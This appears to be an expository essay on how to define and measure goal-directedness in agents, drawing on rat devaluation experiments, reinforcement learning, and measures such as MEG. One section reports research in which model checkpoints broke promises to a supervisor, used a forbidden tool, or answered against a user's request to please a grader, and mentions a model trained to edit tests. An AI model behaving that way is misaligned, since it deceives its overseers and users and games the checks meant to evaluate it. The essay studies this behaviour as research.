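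Sommer and Schilling also proved that accurate prediction cannot determine this measure of closeness. Suppose the agent's hidden state is (0, 0) and two possible goals are at (1, 0) and (0, 2). The first is closer. If we multiply every first coordinate by ten and adjust the world model to match, its predictions are just as accurate, but the first goal is now at (10, 0) and the second is closer. In A*, a bad heuristic can't change the destination, because a separate stopping test determines it. RP1's planner has no such test, so a critic that misjudges closeness can send the agent to the wrong place.

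### What replacing a part can settle

Anyone who can run RP1 can determine whether it is heading for a particular state by swapping the goal image and seeing whether the planned route changes to suit. However, this test covers only goals that can be expressed as a picture of an end state, which excludes a goal like "visit both rooms".

MuZero has no goal input to swap, so the closest test is to change its predicted rewards. If it then chooses different actions, those predictions were influencing its choices. If it doesn't, the result is ambiguous, because value estimates learned from the old rewards or a strong policy prior could be hiding the effect of the change. Removing both, as He et al. did, would resolve the ambiguity in principle, but it can also stop the search from working.

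We can learn which outcomes the value head assigns high value to by testing it on situations that differ in one respect. For example, if cheese was always yellow in training, we could compare the value head's outputs for a room with white cheese and a room with a yellow ball. This works best for situations close to the training experience, because Hamrick and colleagues found errors in situations further from it.

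Replacing the world model while keeping the goal is harder than the structural definition of goal-directedness might suggest, because a learned reward model or critic takes hidden states as input and its outputs are meaningful only for the states it was trained on. Sommer and Schilling had to retrain RP1's planner for each new world model. *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026) describes an agent that had to adapt to damaged hardware using only the rewards its world model predicted. It recovered at first but did not remain stable, probably because updating the model shifted its hidden states away from those on which it had learned to predict rewards.

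When the reward model, value head and prior disagree, no single component determines what the system will do, so we have to run the whole search to find out. The system's choice may depend on how long the search runs. The mouse with the 0.99 prior goes left with 50 simulations and right with 500, although all three components are the same in both cases.

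## Model-free policies and the test of changed outcomes

A model-free policy runs no built-in search, so it has no target or reward table that a tester could replace. Psychologists cannot edit a rat's goals either, so they change its circumstances and watch what it does. *Hierarchical Action Control*, a review of this research, calls an action goal-directed if it is sensitive both to whether the action causes its consequences and to how valuable those consequences are. A rat's lever pressing is goal-directed if the rat presses because it expects pressing to produce food and wants food now. Otherwise psychologists usually call the pressing a habit.

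To test the expectation, experimenters train a rat to press a lever for food and then start delivering the food whether or not it presses. According to *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, animals then press less, which suggests that they had been tracking whether pressing affected the delivery of food. To test the desire, experimenters keep the lever working as before but make the food less attractive. This procedure, called outcome devaluation, is the original revaluation test.

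### Spoiling the reward

*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the first experiment to show the effect with illness, which Adams and Dickinson published in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenters then made one group ill with an injection whenever it ate the pellets, while a second group had the pellets and the illness at separate times. When the rats got the lever back, the first group pressed less. No pellets arrived during this test, so the rats could not have learned from it that pressing now led to something unpleasant. They had to combine two facts they had learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are bad.

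Drummond and Niv (2024) contrast two older theories that make different predictions about this experiment. In Edward Thorndike's theory, reward strengthens a link between a situation and a response, and the link contains no information about the food, so spoiling the food should make no difference until the rat earns some. In Edward Tolman's theory, the rat learns which action leads to which outcome, so it should immediately press less.

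Each theory fit some rats. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) reviews experiments in which moderately trained rats pressed the lever less after the reward was devalued, but extensively trained rats did not. Extensive training had turned a goal-directed action into a habit. This did not happen when the rats could take two actions that earned different rewards.

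Daw and colleagues explain the pattern with reinforcement learning. A model-free learner stores, or "caches", one number for each action in each situation, while a model-based learner searches a tree of possible futures. They propose that the brain does both and relies on whichever estimate is less uncertain. Search makes better use of limited experience, so it dominates early in training. But each step of a search adds some error, while looking up a stored number adds almost none, so after long training the stored numbers come to control the actions furthest from the reward. In their simulations, lever pressing became habitual while the last step, going to the food tray, stayed goal-directed. Evidence from rats supports this result, though less strongly for the food tray. Kool et al. (2018) describe the same trade-off in work on people: planning adapts without relearning but takes more time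 and computation.

A rat can therefore press the lever out of habit but walk to the tray because it wants the food. So whether the rat's behavior is goal-directed depends on the action and on how much training the rat has had.

### A mouse with stored values

Q-learning is a standard model-free method that works by caching. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the software mouse in the two-room maze receives its reward as soon as it turns, 1 for left (cheese) and 0.6 for right (water). After each left turn it updates the stored value:

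Q(left) ← Q(left) + α × (r − Q(left))

Here r is the reward it received and α is the learning rate, say 0.2. After long training, Q(left) is 1 and Q(right) is 0.6. The cheese then goes bad and its reward drops to 0.

| Visits to the bad cheese | Q(left) | Q(right) | Next turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | left |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | left |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.6 | left |
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.6 | right |

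The mouse needs three bad visits before it stops turning left, and if we switched off its learning, it would never stop. If we had given it the bad cheese outside the maze, as Adams and Dickinson did with the pellets, it would have learned nothing useful, because it has no stored fact connecting "left" with cheese.

In the full maze, where the mouse first walks into the room and then eats, a bad meal takes longer to affect the value of turning left. Q-learning updates that value from the stored value of eating, and the first bad meal lowers only the value of eating. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of turning left starts at 0.9 and is still 0.9 after the first trip. It falls to 0.864 after the second trip and drops below 0.54, the value of turning right, after the seventh.

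A higher learning rate would speed this up without making the mouse goal-directed. With α = 1, the mouse in the simple maze would switch after one bad visit, but a mouse that knew which turn led to the cheese and that the cheese had gone bad would switch without a bad visit.

### When a failed test misleads

A rat that keeps pressing may be acting out of habit, or it may not have learned that the food is now bad. Balleine and colleagues found a case of the latter. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar water. Half of the rats received an injection that made them ill right after they drank the sugar water. The other half received it six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the drink. When tested without sugar water the next day, the first group performed the final action less often than the second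 group but performed the opening action just as often.

A further experiment suggests that the opening action was not a habit. Rats that tasted the sugar water again after their illness, away from the chain and lever, also cut back on the opening action. Balleine and colleagues argue that illness alone does not change how much a rat values the sugar water when it performs that action. The rat has to discover that the sugar water now tastes bad. PlaNet failed in a similar way in the previous section, because its reward model kept predicting too high a reward for an outcome that had lost most of its value.

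This problem also arises in research on people. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that an experiment can make goal-directed actions look like habits if it does not devalue the outcome enough. Habits are also hard to produce in the laboratory. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five experiments, conducted from 2011 to 2016, that failed to make people's behaviour more habitual through repetition. So a change in behaviour after devaluation is fairly good evidence of a goal, but the absence of a change is weak evidence of a habit unless the experimenter has checked that the outcome lost its value.

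### The two-step task

In 2011 Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published a test that distinguishes the two kinds of learning in people without having to make a food reward unpleasant. The participant first chooses between options A and B. Option A leads to room 1 in 70% of trials and to room 2 in 30%, while option B does the reverse. In each room the participant chooses again and may win money. The odds of winning change slowly during the test.

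The informative trials have an unlikely transition. Suppose a participant chooses A, makes the unlikely transition to room 2, and wins. A simple model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because a win followed it. A model-based learner becomes more likely to choose B, because B leads to room 2 more often. People's choices showed a mixture of the two patterns.

In 2018, Wang and colleagues used a model-free method to train a recurrent network on a version of this task. A recurrent network carries activations from one step to the next, which gives it a kind of memory, and this one also received its previous action and reward as inputs. When they froze its weights after training, its choices showed the model-based pattern. Model-free training can therefore produce a policy that adapts to recent rewards in ways that a table of stored values cannot, so we can't infer from the training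 method alone that a policy is a set of habits.

Passing the two-step task does not prove that a system plans. Akam, Costa and Dayan pointed out in 2015 that a learner could remember which room has recently been giving rewards and store a choice for each case, such as "if room 2 is giving rewards, choose B". This learner would pass as a planner does, but without predicting where B leads. To distinguish the two, we could swap the rooms that A and B usually lead to and let the system observe the new transitions without any rewards. A planner could use this information at once, whereas a learner with stored choices would keep choosing the wrong option. A later section covers whether some networks trained without a planner plan internally.

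### A rule that solves mazes

*Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* compares the psychologists' definition with the idea of goal-directedness in AI safety. In a comment on the post, the safety researcher Rohin Shah offers the difficult case of a program that solves mazes by always following the wall on its right. The rule is hard-coded, so the program has no model of the maze and has learned nothing. Yet it reaches the end of any maze without loops, and Shah considers it at least somewhat goal-directed.

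In the small maze where A* searched for a route to the cheese, this program would take the shortest route to D1 if it started in A1 facing B1. It would still take that route if we poisoned the cheese. If we crossed its wires so that the command to turn right turned it left, it would keep issuing the same commands. It therefore fails both parts of the psychologists' definition.

Strictly speaking, I think the best description is that the program reliably reaches the end of mazes and that its programmer wanted it to. That reliability is useful for prediction. But the psychologists' tests concern what controls an action, and a system can reach an outcome in many environments even if the value of that outcome doesn't influence what it does.

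### Counting the training process as part of the agent

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a more inclusive criterion. A system is an agent if it would have adopted a different policy had its actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse stands on ice in the middle of three squares. It moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability

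0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. Now suppose the ice gets worse, and the mouse slips three times out of four. The two probabilities swap, so the mouse should aim left. If it does so once it has become aware of the change, it meets the criterion.

The mouse may learn about the change through repeated trials. Devaluation experiments rule this out by testing the rat before it can learn from pressing the lever again. We would therefore classify a Q-learning mouse differently under the two criteria, and the classification also depends on whether we include its training.

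| System | Responds to a devalued outcome before retraining | Would adapt if its actions had other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with an up-to-date model and reward table | yes | yes |
| Q-learner's table, frozen | no | no |
| Q-learner's table plus continued training | no | yes |
| Right-hand-rule program | no | no |

Kenton and colleagues accept that the training process is an agent and that the frozen policy it produces generally is not. They treat a thermostat similarly. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would behave as before, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. In their view, simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

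This seems right as an account of where the behaviour came from, but it is less helpful to someone who has to predict what a network will do once training has ended. If the ice gets worse after the weights are frozen, it doesn't matter that further training would have adapted the network to it. A network with frozen weights can sometimes still adapt, though. The one that Wang and colleagues trained could do so through its activations, so it might meet the criterion without further training.

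The criterion can also distinguish what an agent values for its own sake from what it values as a means. The tester cuts the link between an outcome and its consequences, lets the agent learn this, and checks whether the agent still adapts to changes in the outcome. If the mouse learned that its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would stop adjusting to the ice, because it had cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

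The test's verdicts depend on how the tester describes the system. Many model-free methods train two parts together, an actor that picks actions and a critic that estimates how much reward they will bring. In a detailed description, these are two agents. The actor tries to follow the critic's estimates, and the critic tries to predict accurately. In a coarser description, they form one agent that tries to obtain reward. If the tester leaves the true goal out of the description, the test will label one of that goal's causes as the goal instead. MacDermott and colleagues also object that the tester has to label some of the variables by hand, and that the test gives only a yes or no.

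### Does a trained policy want reward?

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that using reward to train a policy does not imply that the trained policy wants reward. de Font Reaulx notes that people expect reward to play both roles, as a simple signal that drives learning and as the thing the agent tries to achieve. Turner's essay concerns policies trained with model-free policy gradient methods. It defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward.

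Turner starts from what reward does to a network. In REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, the update after an action is

θ ← θ + α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

where θ stands for the network's weights and R is the return. The last term, the gradient, is the direction in which to change the weights to make action a more likely in state s. Suppose a mouse has a single weight x and turns left with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). At x = 0 it turns left half the time. If it goes left and receives a return of 1, the gradient is 0.5, so with α = 1 the weight rises to 0.5 and the probability to about 62%.

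The return affects how far the weights move, but the mouse neither receives it as an input nor has to predict it. If the cheese becomes worthless, R is 0, so the update is 0, and a mouse that always turns left keeps turning left. In practice, most versions first subtract the expected return from R, so a lower return than expected makes the action less likely. The policy doesn't have to represent reward in either case, but it can, and doing so would have helped Wang's network, which took its last reward as an input.

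Turner's next premise is that reward strengthens the computations that produced the rewarded behaviour. If a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting trash in a can, the robot is mostly processing information about trash at those moments, so training strengthens its tendency to deal with trash. When it later learns what the button does, it has no trained tendency to act for the sake of the button. One might object that the robot could have been computing "trash leads to reward" all along. Turner answers that a robot in a blue room could equally have been computing "trash leads to a blue wall", and nobody expects it to end up pursuing blue walls.

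This answer works much less well for language models. They are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so they can have thoughts about the grader from the start, and reinforcement learning can strengthen those thoughts. The essay left open the effect of this earlier training, and Turner has since accepted the point.

A common counterargument is that training selects for high reward and should therefore produce agents that seek it. Turner replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing people who care mainly about it. Also, if an agent receives reward exactly when it reaches a red goal, selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching the goal and for approaching red things. I find this convincing for a single task, but less so for a model trained on thousands of different tasks, because "do what the grader rewards" may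 be the only simple strategy that works on all of them. Turner grants that broad training might reinforce computations about reward, though it would also reinforce doing each task.

Theorems guarantee that some learning methods find the policy with the highest reward, but Turner points out that these theorems assume far more exploration than a real agent could survive. They do not imply that a real robot will discover the button, let alone come to want it.

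The last premise is that an intelligent agent that cares about trash would avoid the button, since pressing it would train the agent to care about the button instead. This is the weakest premise here because it assumes that the agent already has a stable goal and can foresee how training would change it, which is a lot to assume of a model-free policy. Turner's argument shows that reward is not by definition a trained policy's goal, but whether some policies come to pursue it is an empirical question.

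### Language models and their graders

The best evidence so far comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs. Their experiment is in effect a revaluation test, because they change the model's beliefs about which behaviour earns approval and then check what it does without giving it any reward.

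To change the model's beliefs, the researchers trained two copies of it on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader prefers one thing and OpenAI's leadership, or its users, prefer the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The researchers made the two parties disagree because a model trained only on documents about the grader might infer that users want the same thing, and follow the grader's preference to please the users. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so they give the model no such behavior to imitate.

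Højmark and colleagues tested checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could then complete its coding task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards task completion | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
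|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint mostly chose the option the grader preferred. A model that only wanted to finish its tasks would have broken the promise in both conditions. One that wanted to please OpenAI's leadership would have done the opposite of what the late checkpoint did, since in each condition the leadership preferred the option the grader did not.

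The same trend appeared, on average, with harmless choices such as single or double quotation marks in code, though it was unclear in some coding environments. When the documents contrasted two other parties, such as users and leadership, the results changed comparatively little over the run. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints were just better at absorbing documents. Deliberately training a model to cheat had a larger effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks in which it learned to edit the tests. On short programming problems, the trained model's average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. Similar training raised the shift for another model, Kimi K2.5, from 2 points to 15.

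The late checkpoint may not be a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, which requires an agent to choose reward reliably. In one transcript, a user asked for an odd number, but the model could see that a grader was rewarding even numbers, and it gave an even one. The model chose reward over the task in that case, though Højmark and colleagues picked the transcript as an illustration. Across their tests, the o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in about 40% of transcripts. This is a lot, but the tests were designed to bring out such behaviour.

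A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show whether a grader influences its behaviour. A model can mention a grader without acting because of it, and *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) codes private reasoning separately for mentioning the grader and for giving the grader as a reason to answer. A model can also take a grader into account without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that when researchers steered Claude Fable 5's activations against its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. Some models recognise a test of reward-seeking and side with the user because they expect graders to reward that, so Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt.

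The method has the same weakness as devaluation in rats. A model that shows no effect may not have absorbed the new belief or may not have recalled it during the task, and it took many attempts to find documents that worked reliably. The o3 results also come from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks. Since the checkpoints had no safety training, the percentages may not apply to the o3 that OpenAI released.

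The experiment also doesn't show why the late checkpoint sides with the grader. It might value approval for its own sake, or seek approval for some further purpose, such as avoiding changes to its weights. Kenton and colleagues' method for separating ends from means suggests testing this by convincing the model that the grader's verdict no longer has any consequences, then seeing whether it still tries to please the grader.

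## Goals as predictions of behaviour

Devaluation tests are meant to show what controls an action. An observer taking Dennett's intentional stance sets that question aside, treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, works out what such an agent would do, and predicts that the system will do it. On this view, a system has a goal to the extent that assuming it has that goal lets an observer predict what it does.

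*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) contrasts this with the physical stance, in which the observer predicts a system's behaviour from the laws of physics and what the system is made of. An observer could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but would then have to explain why it follows a parabola, while Newton's laws predict the whole path directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The paper's last example is the policy network of AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero. The network plays well even without search. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts much of its play.

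A goal's usefulness for prediction also depends on what else the observer knows. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah gives the example of OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2. An observer who knows only that it wins can do little better than assume it is trying to win. Knowing that it learned by playing against itself also lets the observer predict where it will do badly, such as against opponents who use a trick it never met in training. So when our best model of a system is that it pursues a goal, this may be mainly because we know little about the system. Shah therefore looks for a goal that accurately predicts behaviour in new situations.

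### A utility function for any behaviour

Shah also raised the best-known objection to defining goals by prediction alone. Some people had argued that a superintelligent AI would pursue goals because it would have to act as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, or others could exploit it. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises Shah's reply that this does not follow, because any behaviour maximises some utility function but not all behaviour is goal-directed.

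The first premise is easy to prove. For any policy, we can define a utility function that gives 1 point whenever the system does what that policy would do, and 0 otherwise. The policy maximises this function. A robot that only twitches, for example, maximises a function that rewards each twitch. If episodes can end early, an agent might sacrifice one point to prolong the episode and earn more later. Giving it no points after its first departure from the policy removes that incentive.

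This function fits perfectly, but it is useless for prediction because we have to know the whole policy before we can write the function down. We could exclude it by allowing only functions of the state of the world, but that would also exclude some real goals. If a mouse wants to visit both rooms, for example, its final position doesn't show whether it succeeded.

One reply to Shah is that training usually scores a system on the outcomes it produces, so it would eliminate a system that preferred to run in circles. Shah accepts that arguments of this kind can work, but they rely on facts about how people train AI, which don't follow from the mathematics of utility functions.

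### Penalising complicated goals

Orseau and colleagues exclude trivial fits by penalising complexity. They compare two kinds of description. A "device" is a rule that maps what the system has observed and done so far to its next action. An "agent" is a utility function, together with the assumption that the system mostly does what maximises it. In the general version of their method, a description that is ℓ bits long gets a prior weight of 2^−ℓ. They start with even odds between agents and devices and apply Bayes' rule:

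P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

M_agent is the average probability that the agent descriptions gave to the observed behaviour, weighted by their priors. M_device is the same average for the device descriptions. The function that rewards a robot for following its own policy has no advantage here, because it has to specify the policy, so it is about as long as the device description.

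In one example of the method, a triangle moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. The triangle can be modelled as an agent that wants one of the balloons and makes mistakes at some unknown rate, or as a device that reacts only to its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. Even with that restriction, the device could follow any of about 10^14 rules.

Suppose the triangle is moving right and takes ten more steps across empty floor, straight towards the red balloon. The agent descriptions give this a probability of about 1/4 × 1/11 ≈ 0.023, where 1/4 is the prior for red and 1/11 comes from averaging over all possible error rates. The device descriptions give it 6/(11 × 12 × 13) ≈ 0.0035, because they include no prior information about which move follows which situation. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore about 87%. If it walks over the balloon and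 continues for ten more steps, with no other balloon ahead, the odds become thousands to one in favour of a device that keeps going straight.

The result depends on how we measure complexity. If only length counts, adding a general planning program turns an agent description into a device description, so the agent description can be shorter by at most the length of that program. Orseau and colleagues could also penalise device descriptions for computing time, but the planning in agent descriptions would go unpenalised, so almost everything might then look like an agent. They suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on long utility functions. They call their definition "relative" because the probability it gives is a particular observer's.

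Xu and Rivera (2024) use sparse rewards, which are zero almost everywhere. By contrast, the function that rewards a robot for following its own policy is as dense as possible, because it gives a reward at every step. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, Xu and Rivera treated sparsity as a sign of goal-directedness, trained networks on sparse and dense objectives, and then trained a classifier to identify from a network's activations which kind of objective it was trained on. Such a classifier can assess a network without a candidate goal, but it needs access to the network's internals. Its labels are also debatable, because a mouse trained with a dense reward for every step towards the cheese could pursue cheese just as persistently as one trained with a sparse reward.

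### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues define maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) as how much better than chance we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it optimises a given utility function. A utility function alone predicts only what a perfect agent would do, but a mouse that reaches a piece of cheese four times out of five may still want it. MEG therefore needs a prediction for every level of skill.

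For each level of expected utility that some policy can achieve, MEG uses the most random policy that achieves it. This assumes nothing about the mouse except how well it does. Randomness here means entropy, the average of −ln π(a | s), where ln is the natural logarithm. To find the policy, we maximise entropy while holding expected utility fixed. At the maximum, ln π(a | s) equals βU(s, a) plus a constant for each state, where U(s, a) is the expected utility of action a in state s and β is the multiplier on the utility constraint. Taking exponentials and making the probabilities add up to 1 gives

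π_β(a | s) = exp(βU(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(βU(s, a′))

The number β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the policy acts at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. MEG is the score of the β that predicts best, minus the score of random guessing:

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π [ Σₜ ( ln π_β(aₜ | sₜ) − ln(1/nₜ) ) ]

E_π is the average over what the real system does, and nₜ is the number of actions available at step t.

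Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse goes towards it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The predicted probability of going towards the cheese is

e^β / (e^β + e^−β) = 1 / (1 + e^−2β)

The best β makes the predicted mouse get the cheese as often as the real one. Setting the expression to 0.8 gives e^(2β) = 4, so β = ln 2. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. With random guessing, it is ln(1/2) ≈ −0.69, so MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the prediction becomes perfect as β goes to infinity, and MEG is 0.69. For a mouse that always turns left, MEG is 0 because it finds the cheese only half the time.

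In longer tasks, the value of an action depends on what the agent will do later. MacDermott and colleagues therefore replace U(s, a) with

Q_β(s, a) = E[ U + (1/β) ln Σₐ′ exp(βQ_β(s′, a′)) ]

where s′ is the next state. This is a softened form of the Bellman equation. When β is large, the second term is close to the value of the best next action, and when β is smaller it allows for later mistakes.

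MEG doesn't depend on the units of utility. If we double every utility, the best β halves and the predictions stay the same. If we instead fixed β at 1, the perfect mouse's average log-probability would be −0.13 with the original utilities and −0.018 with doubled ones, so the mouse would seem to want cheese more just because we had changed the scale.

MEG is 0 for a policy that acts at random. Its maximum is the sum of ln nₜ over all decisions, where nₜ is the number of options at decision t, and a policy reaches it if it is the only optimal one. Ten two-way choices therefore allow a score of up to 6.9, so scores from tasks of different sizes aren't directly comparable. MEG is also 0 for any outcome the system can't affect, because all policies then have the same expected utility and the goal predicts behaviour no better than random guessing. For example, the mouse can't affect the weather,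 so its MEG for sunshine is 0.

A mouse that always avoids the cheese also gets 0.69, because the best β is then minus infinity and the prediction is again perfect. A mouse that goes to the cheese one time in five gets 0.19, the same as one that goes four times in five. MacDermott and colleagues consider this reasonable because MEG measures how unlikely it is that the result was an accident. They mention that any policy that does worse than chance could instead get a negative score. Either convention works, but with theirs we also need the sign of β to tell whether the mouse wants cheese or wants to avoid it.

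### When nobody knows the goal

If we don't know what a system might be optimising, we can calculate MEG for a class of utility functions and take the highest score. Suppose we suspect only that the mouse cares about whether it gets the cheese. Because the units of utility don't matter, we need to try only three functions: one that assigns higher utility to getting the cheese, one that assigns higher utility to missing it, and one that assigns the same utility to both.

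Shah's objection still applies if the class of utility functions is too broad. If the utility function can depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore have the tester choose target variables, which can exclude the actions. They warn, for example, that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very informative. But if the tester leaves out the variable that the system cares about, the score may be misleadingly low. An agent that fetches whatever its instruction names may not seem to want any particular object, so the target variables have to include the instruction.

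MEG can't always separate ends from means. Suppose the mouse's moves affect its chance of eating only by changing where it ends up. MacDermott and colleagues proved that the mouse's MEG score for position must be at least as high as its score for eating. We can turn any utility function over eating into one over positions that makes the same predictions, by giving each position the average utility that follows from it. Kenton and colleagues' method could separate the two goals by cutting the link between position and food, but MEG is calculated with the link in place.

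MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent walks from the top left corner to the top right. A cliff runs along the top row, and on 30% of moves the wind also pushes the agent up one square. The goal is worth +10, the cliff squares −10 and all other squares −1. They calculated MEG both for this reward function and for the best utility function over positions that a small neural network could find.

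| Policy | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the fitted utility |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, 1 goal square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, 2 goal squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, 3 goal squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, 4 goal squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| 10% random actions | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% random actions | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% random actions | 0.20 | 2.9 |

Adding goal squares mostly lowered MEG for the true reward, because the task became easier and doing well at it was weaker evidence of a goal. MEG for the fitted utility function stayed high because the optimal policy kept heading for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted this behaviour better than the true reward did. The candidate goal with the highest MEG can therefore be narrower than the goal that produced the policy.

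With one goal square, the fitted score is lower than the score for the true reward. This should be impossible if the network can represent the true reward, but training can stop at a utility function that isn't the best one. In practice, the method therefore gives only a lower limit on the best possible score.

The most surprising result is the drop to 2.4 for a policy that acts randomly just 10% of the time. MEG assumes that an imperfect agent rarely makes serious mistakes, but these policies acted at random everywhere, including beside the cliff. This mismatch probably explains much of why the scores are low. A system with a low MEG may therefore have the goal but make mistakes in an unusual way.

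### Missing cheese, black holes and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard object that the definition behind MEG gives strange results in unusual cases. In one example, the grid contains no cheese, so every strategy is equally good and the definition can't distinguish a mouse wandering at random from one pursuing cheese. They acknowledge that MEG is 0 here, but point out that 0 is also the highest possible score, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed.

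The best reply is that MEG measures evidence of a goal, and a grid without cheese provides no evidence about whether the mouse wants cheese. The mouse may still want it, and may be searching because it wrongly believes the cheese is there. To find out, we would have to put the mouse in a grid that sometimes contains cheese.

In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. MEG is 0 here too, since the proof requires only that every policy has the same expected utility. Rajcic and Søgaard think the result might depend on how we model the case, because the mouse's moves could lead to different states with the same utility, but that difference doesn't affect the proof. They also imagine a stone in place of the mouse. A stone has only one available action, so its maximum score is ln 1 = 0. More realistic cases, in which a system can act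 but isn't very capable, are harder. Everitt and colleagues (2025) address them by first estimating what a system can do.

A harder problem is how finely to specify the goal. If all the cheese the mouse meets is yellow, and nothing else it meets is yellow, then "cheese" and "yellow things" make the same predictions and get the same score. To separate them, we could offer white cheese on one side and a yellow ball on the other. If the mouse always picks the cheese, MEG is 0.69 for cheese, but it is also 0.69 for yellow things, because the mouse reliably avoids them. We also need trials with yellow cheese and a white ball. If we mix the two kinds of trial equally and the mouse still always picks the cheese, it picks the yellow object half the time, and MEG for yellow things falls to 0.

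We can always invent a finer distinction that our trials don't test, and Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no score will settle every such distinction. In practice, we usually need to settle only the ones that would affect our decisions. We may not need to know whether the mouse prefers mozzarella, but we do need to know whether a language model wants to help users or only to please its grader. The next section covers what behaviour can identify in principle.

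Their last example has two mice, each of which can see what the other decides. Each decision then depends on the other, which creates a loop that the causal diagrams behind MEG do not allow. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A simpler solution is to hold one mouse's policy fixed and treat it as part of the other's environment. This works if the mouse with the fixed policy behaves the same way whatever the other does over time. If it learns to bluff in response, the environment changes along with the policy we are measuring.

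Rajcic and Søgaard take such cases as support for their view that no measure of goal-directedness is objective. Dennett's view allows for this, since several attributions can be valid if they all predict well. However, while MEG depends on the choice of environment, target variables and class of utility functions, it isn't arbitrary, because two people who agree on those choices will get the same score if they calculate it exactly.

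### Does the mechanism matter?

MEG and the agents-and-devices test apply equally to explicit planners, model-based learners, model-free policies and prompted language models, because neither depends on how the system chooses its actions. A planner and a lookup table that make the same moves get the same score, so if all four software mice always go to the cheese, each gets a MEG of 0.69. The tester doesn't need the source code but must be able to run other policies in the environment, so a record of past behaviour isn't enough.

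Shimi argued in 2020 that a definition of goal-directedness should ignore the mechanism, so that systems that behave identically in every environment count as equally goal-directed. Shimi reasoned that people want to know whether an AI is goal-directed in order to predict how safe and useful it will be, and that both depend only on its behaviour.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied by comparing goals to anger. Knowing that someone is angry helps us predict whether they will punch us. But two equally angry people may act differently because one is tired and goes to bed, and a person can pretend to be angry. Ngo thinks it is most natural to understand both anger and goal-directedness as internal states. Another commenter pointed out that a useful predictor of behaviour need not be defined by behaviour. For example, whether a box fits through a door depends only on its size,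 but its label can help us predict whether it will fit.

Shimi conceded that the original argument probably failed, but still thought that systems with identical behaviour should get the same score. Ngo answered that two generally intelligent systems would behave identically in every situation only if they thought in basically the same way, or if one were an infinite lookup table. In realistic cases, knowing the mechanism improves our predictions. For example, the full AlphaGo program searches through possible games, while one of its networks used alone does not. Knowing this helps us predict how each will play in positions we have never seen.

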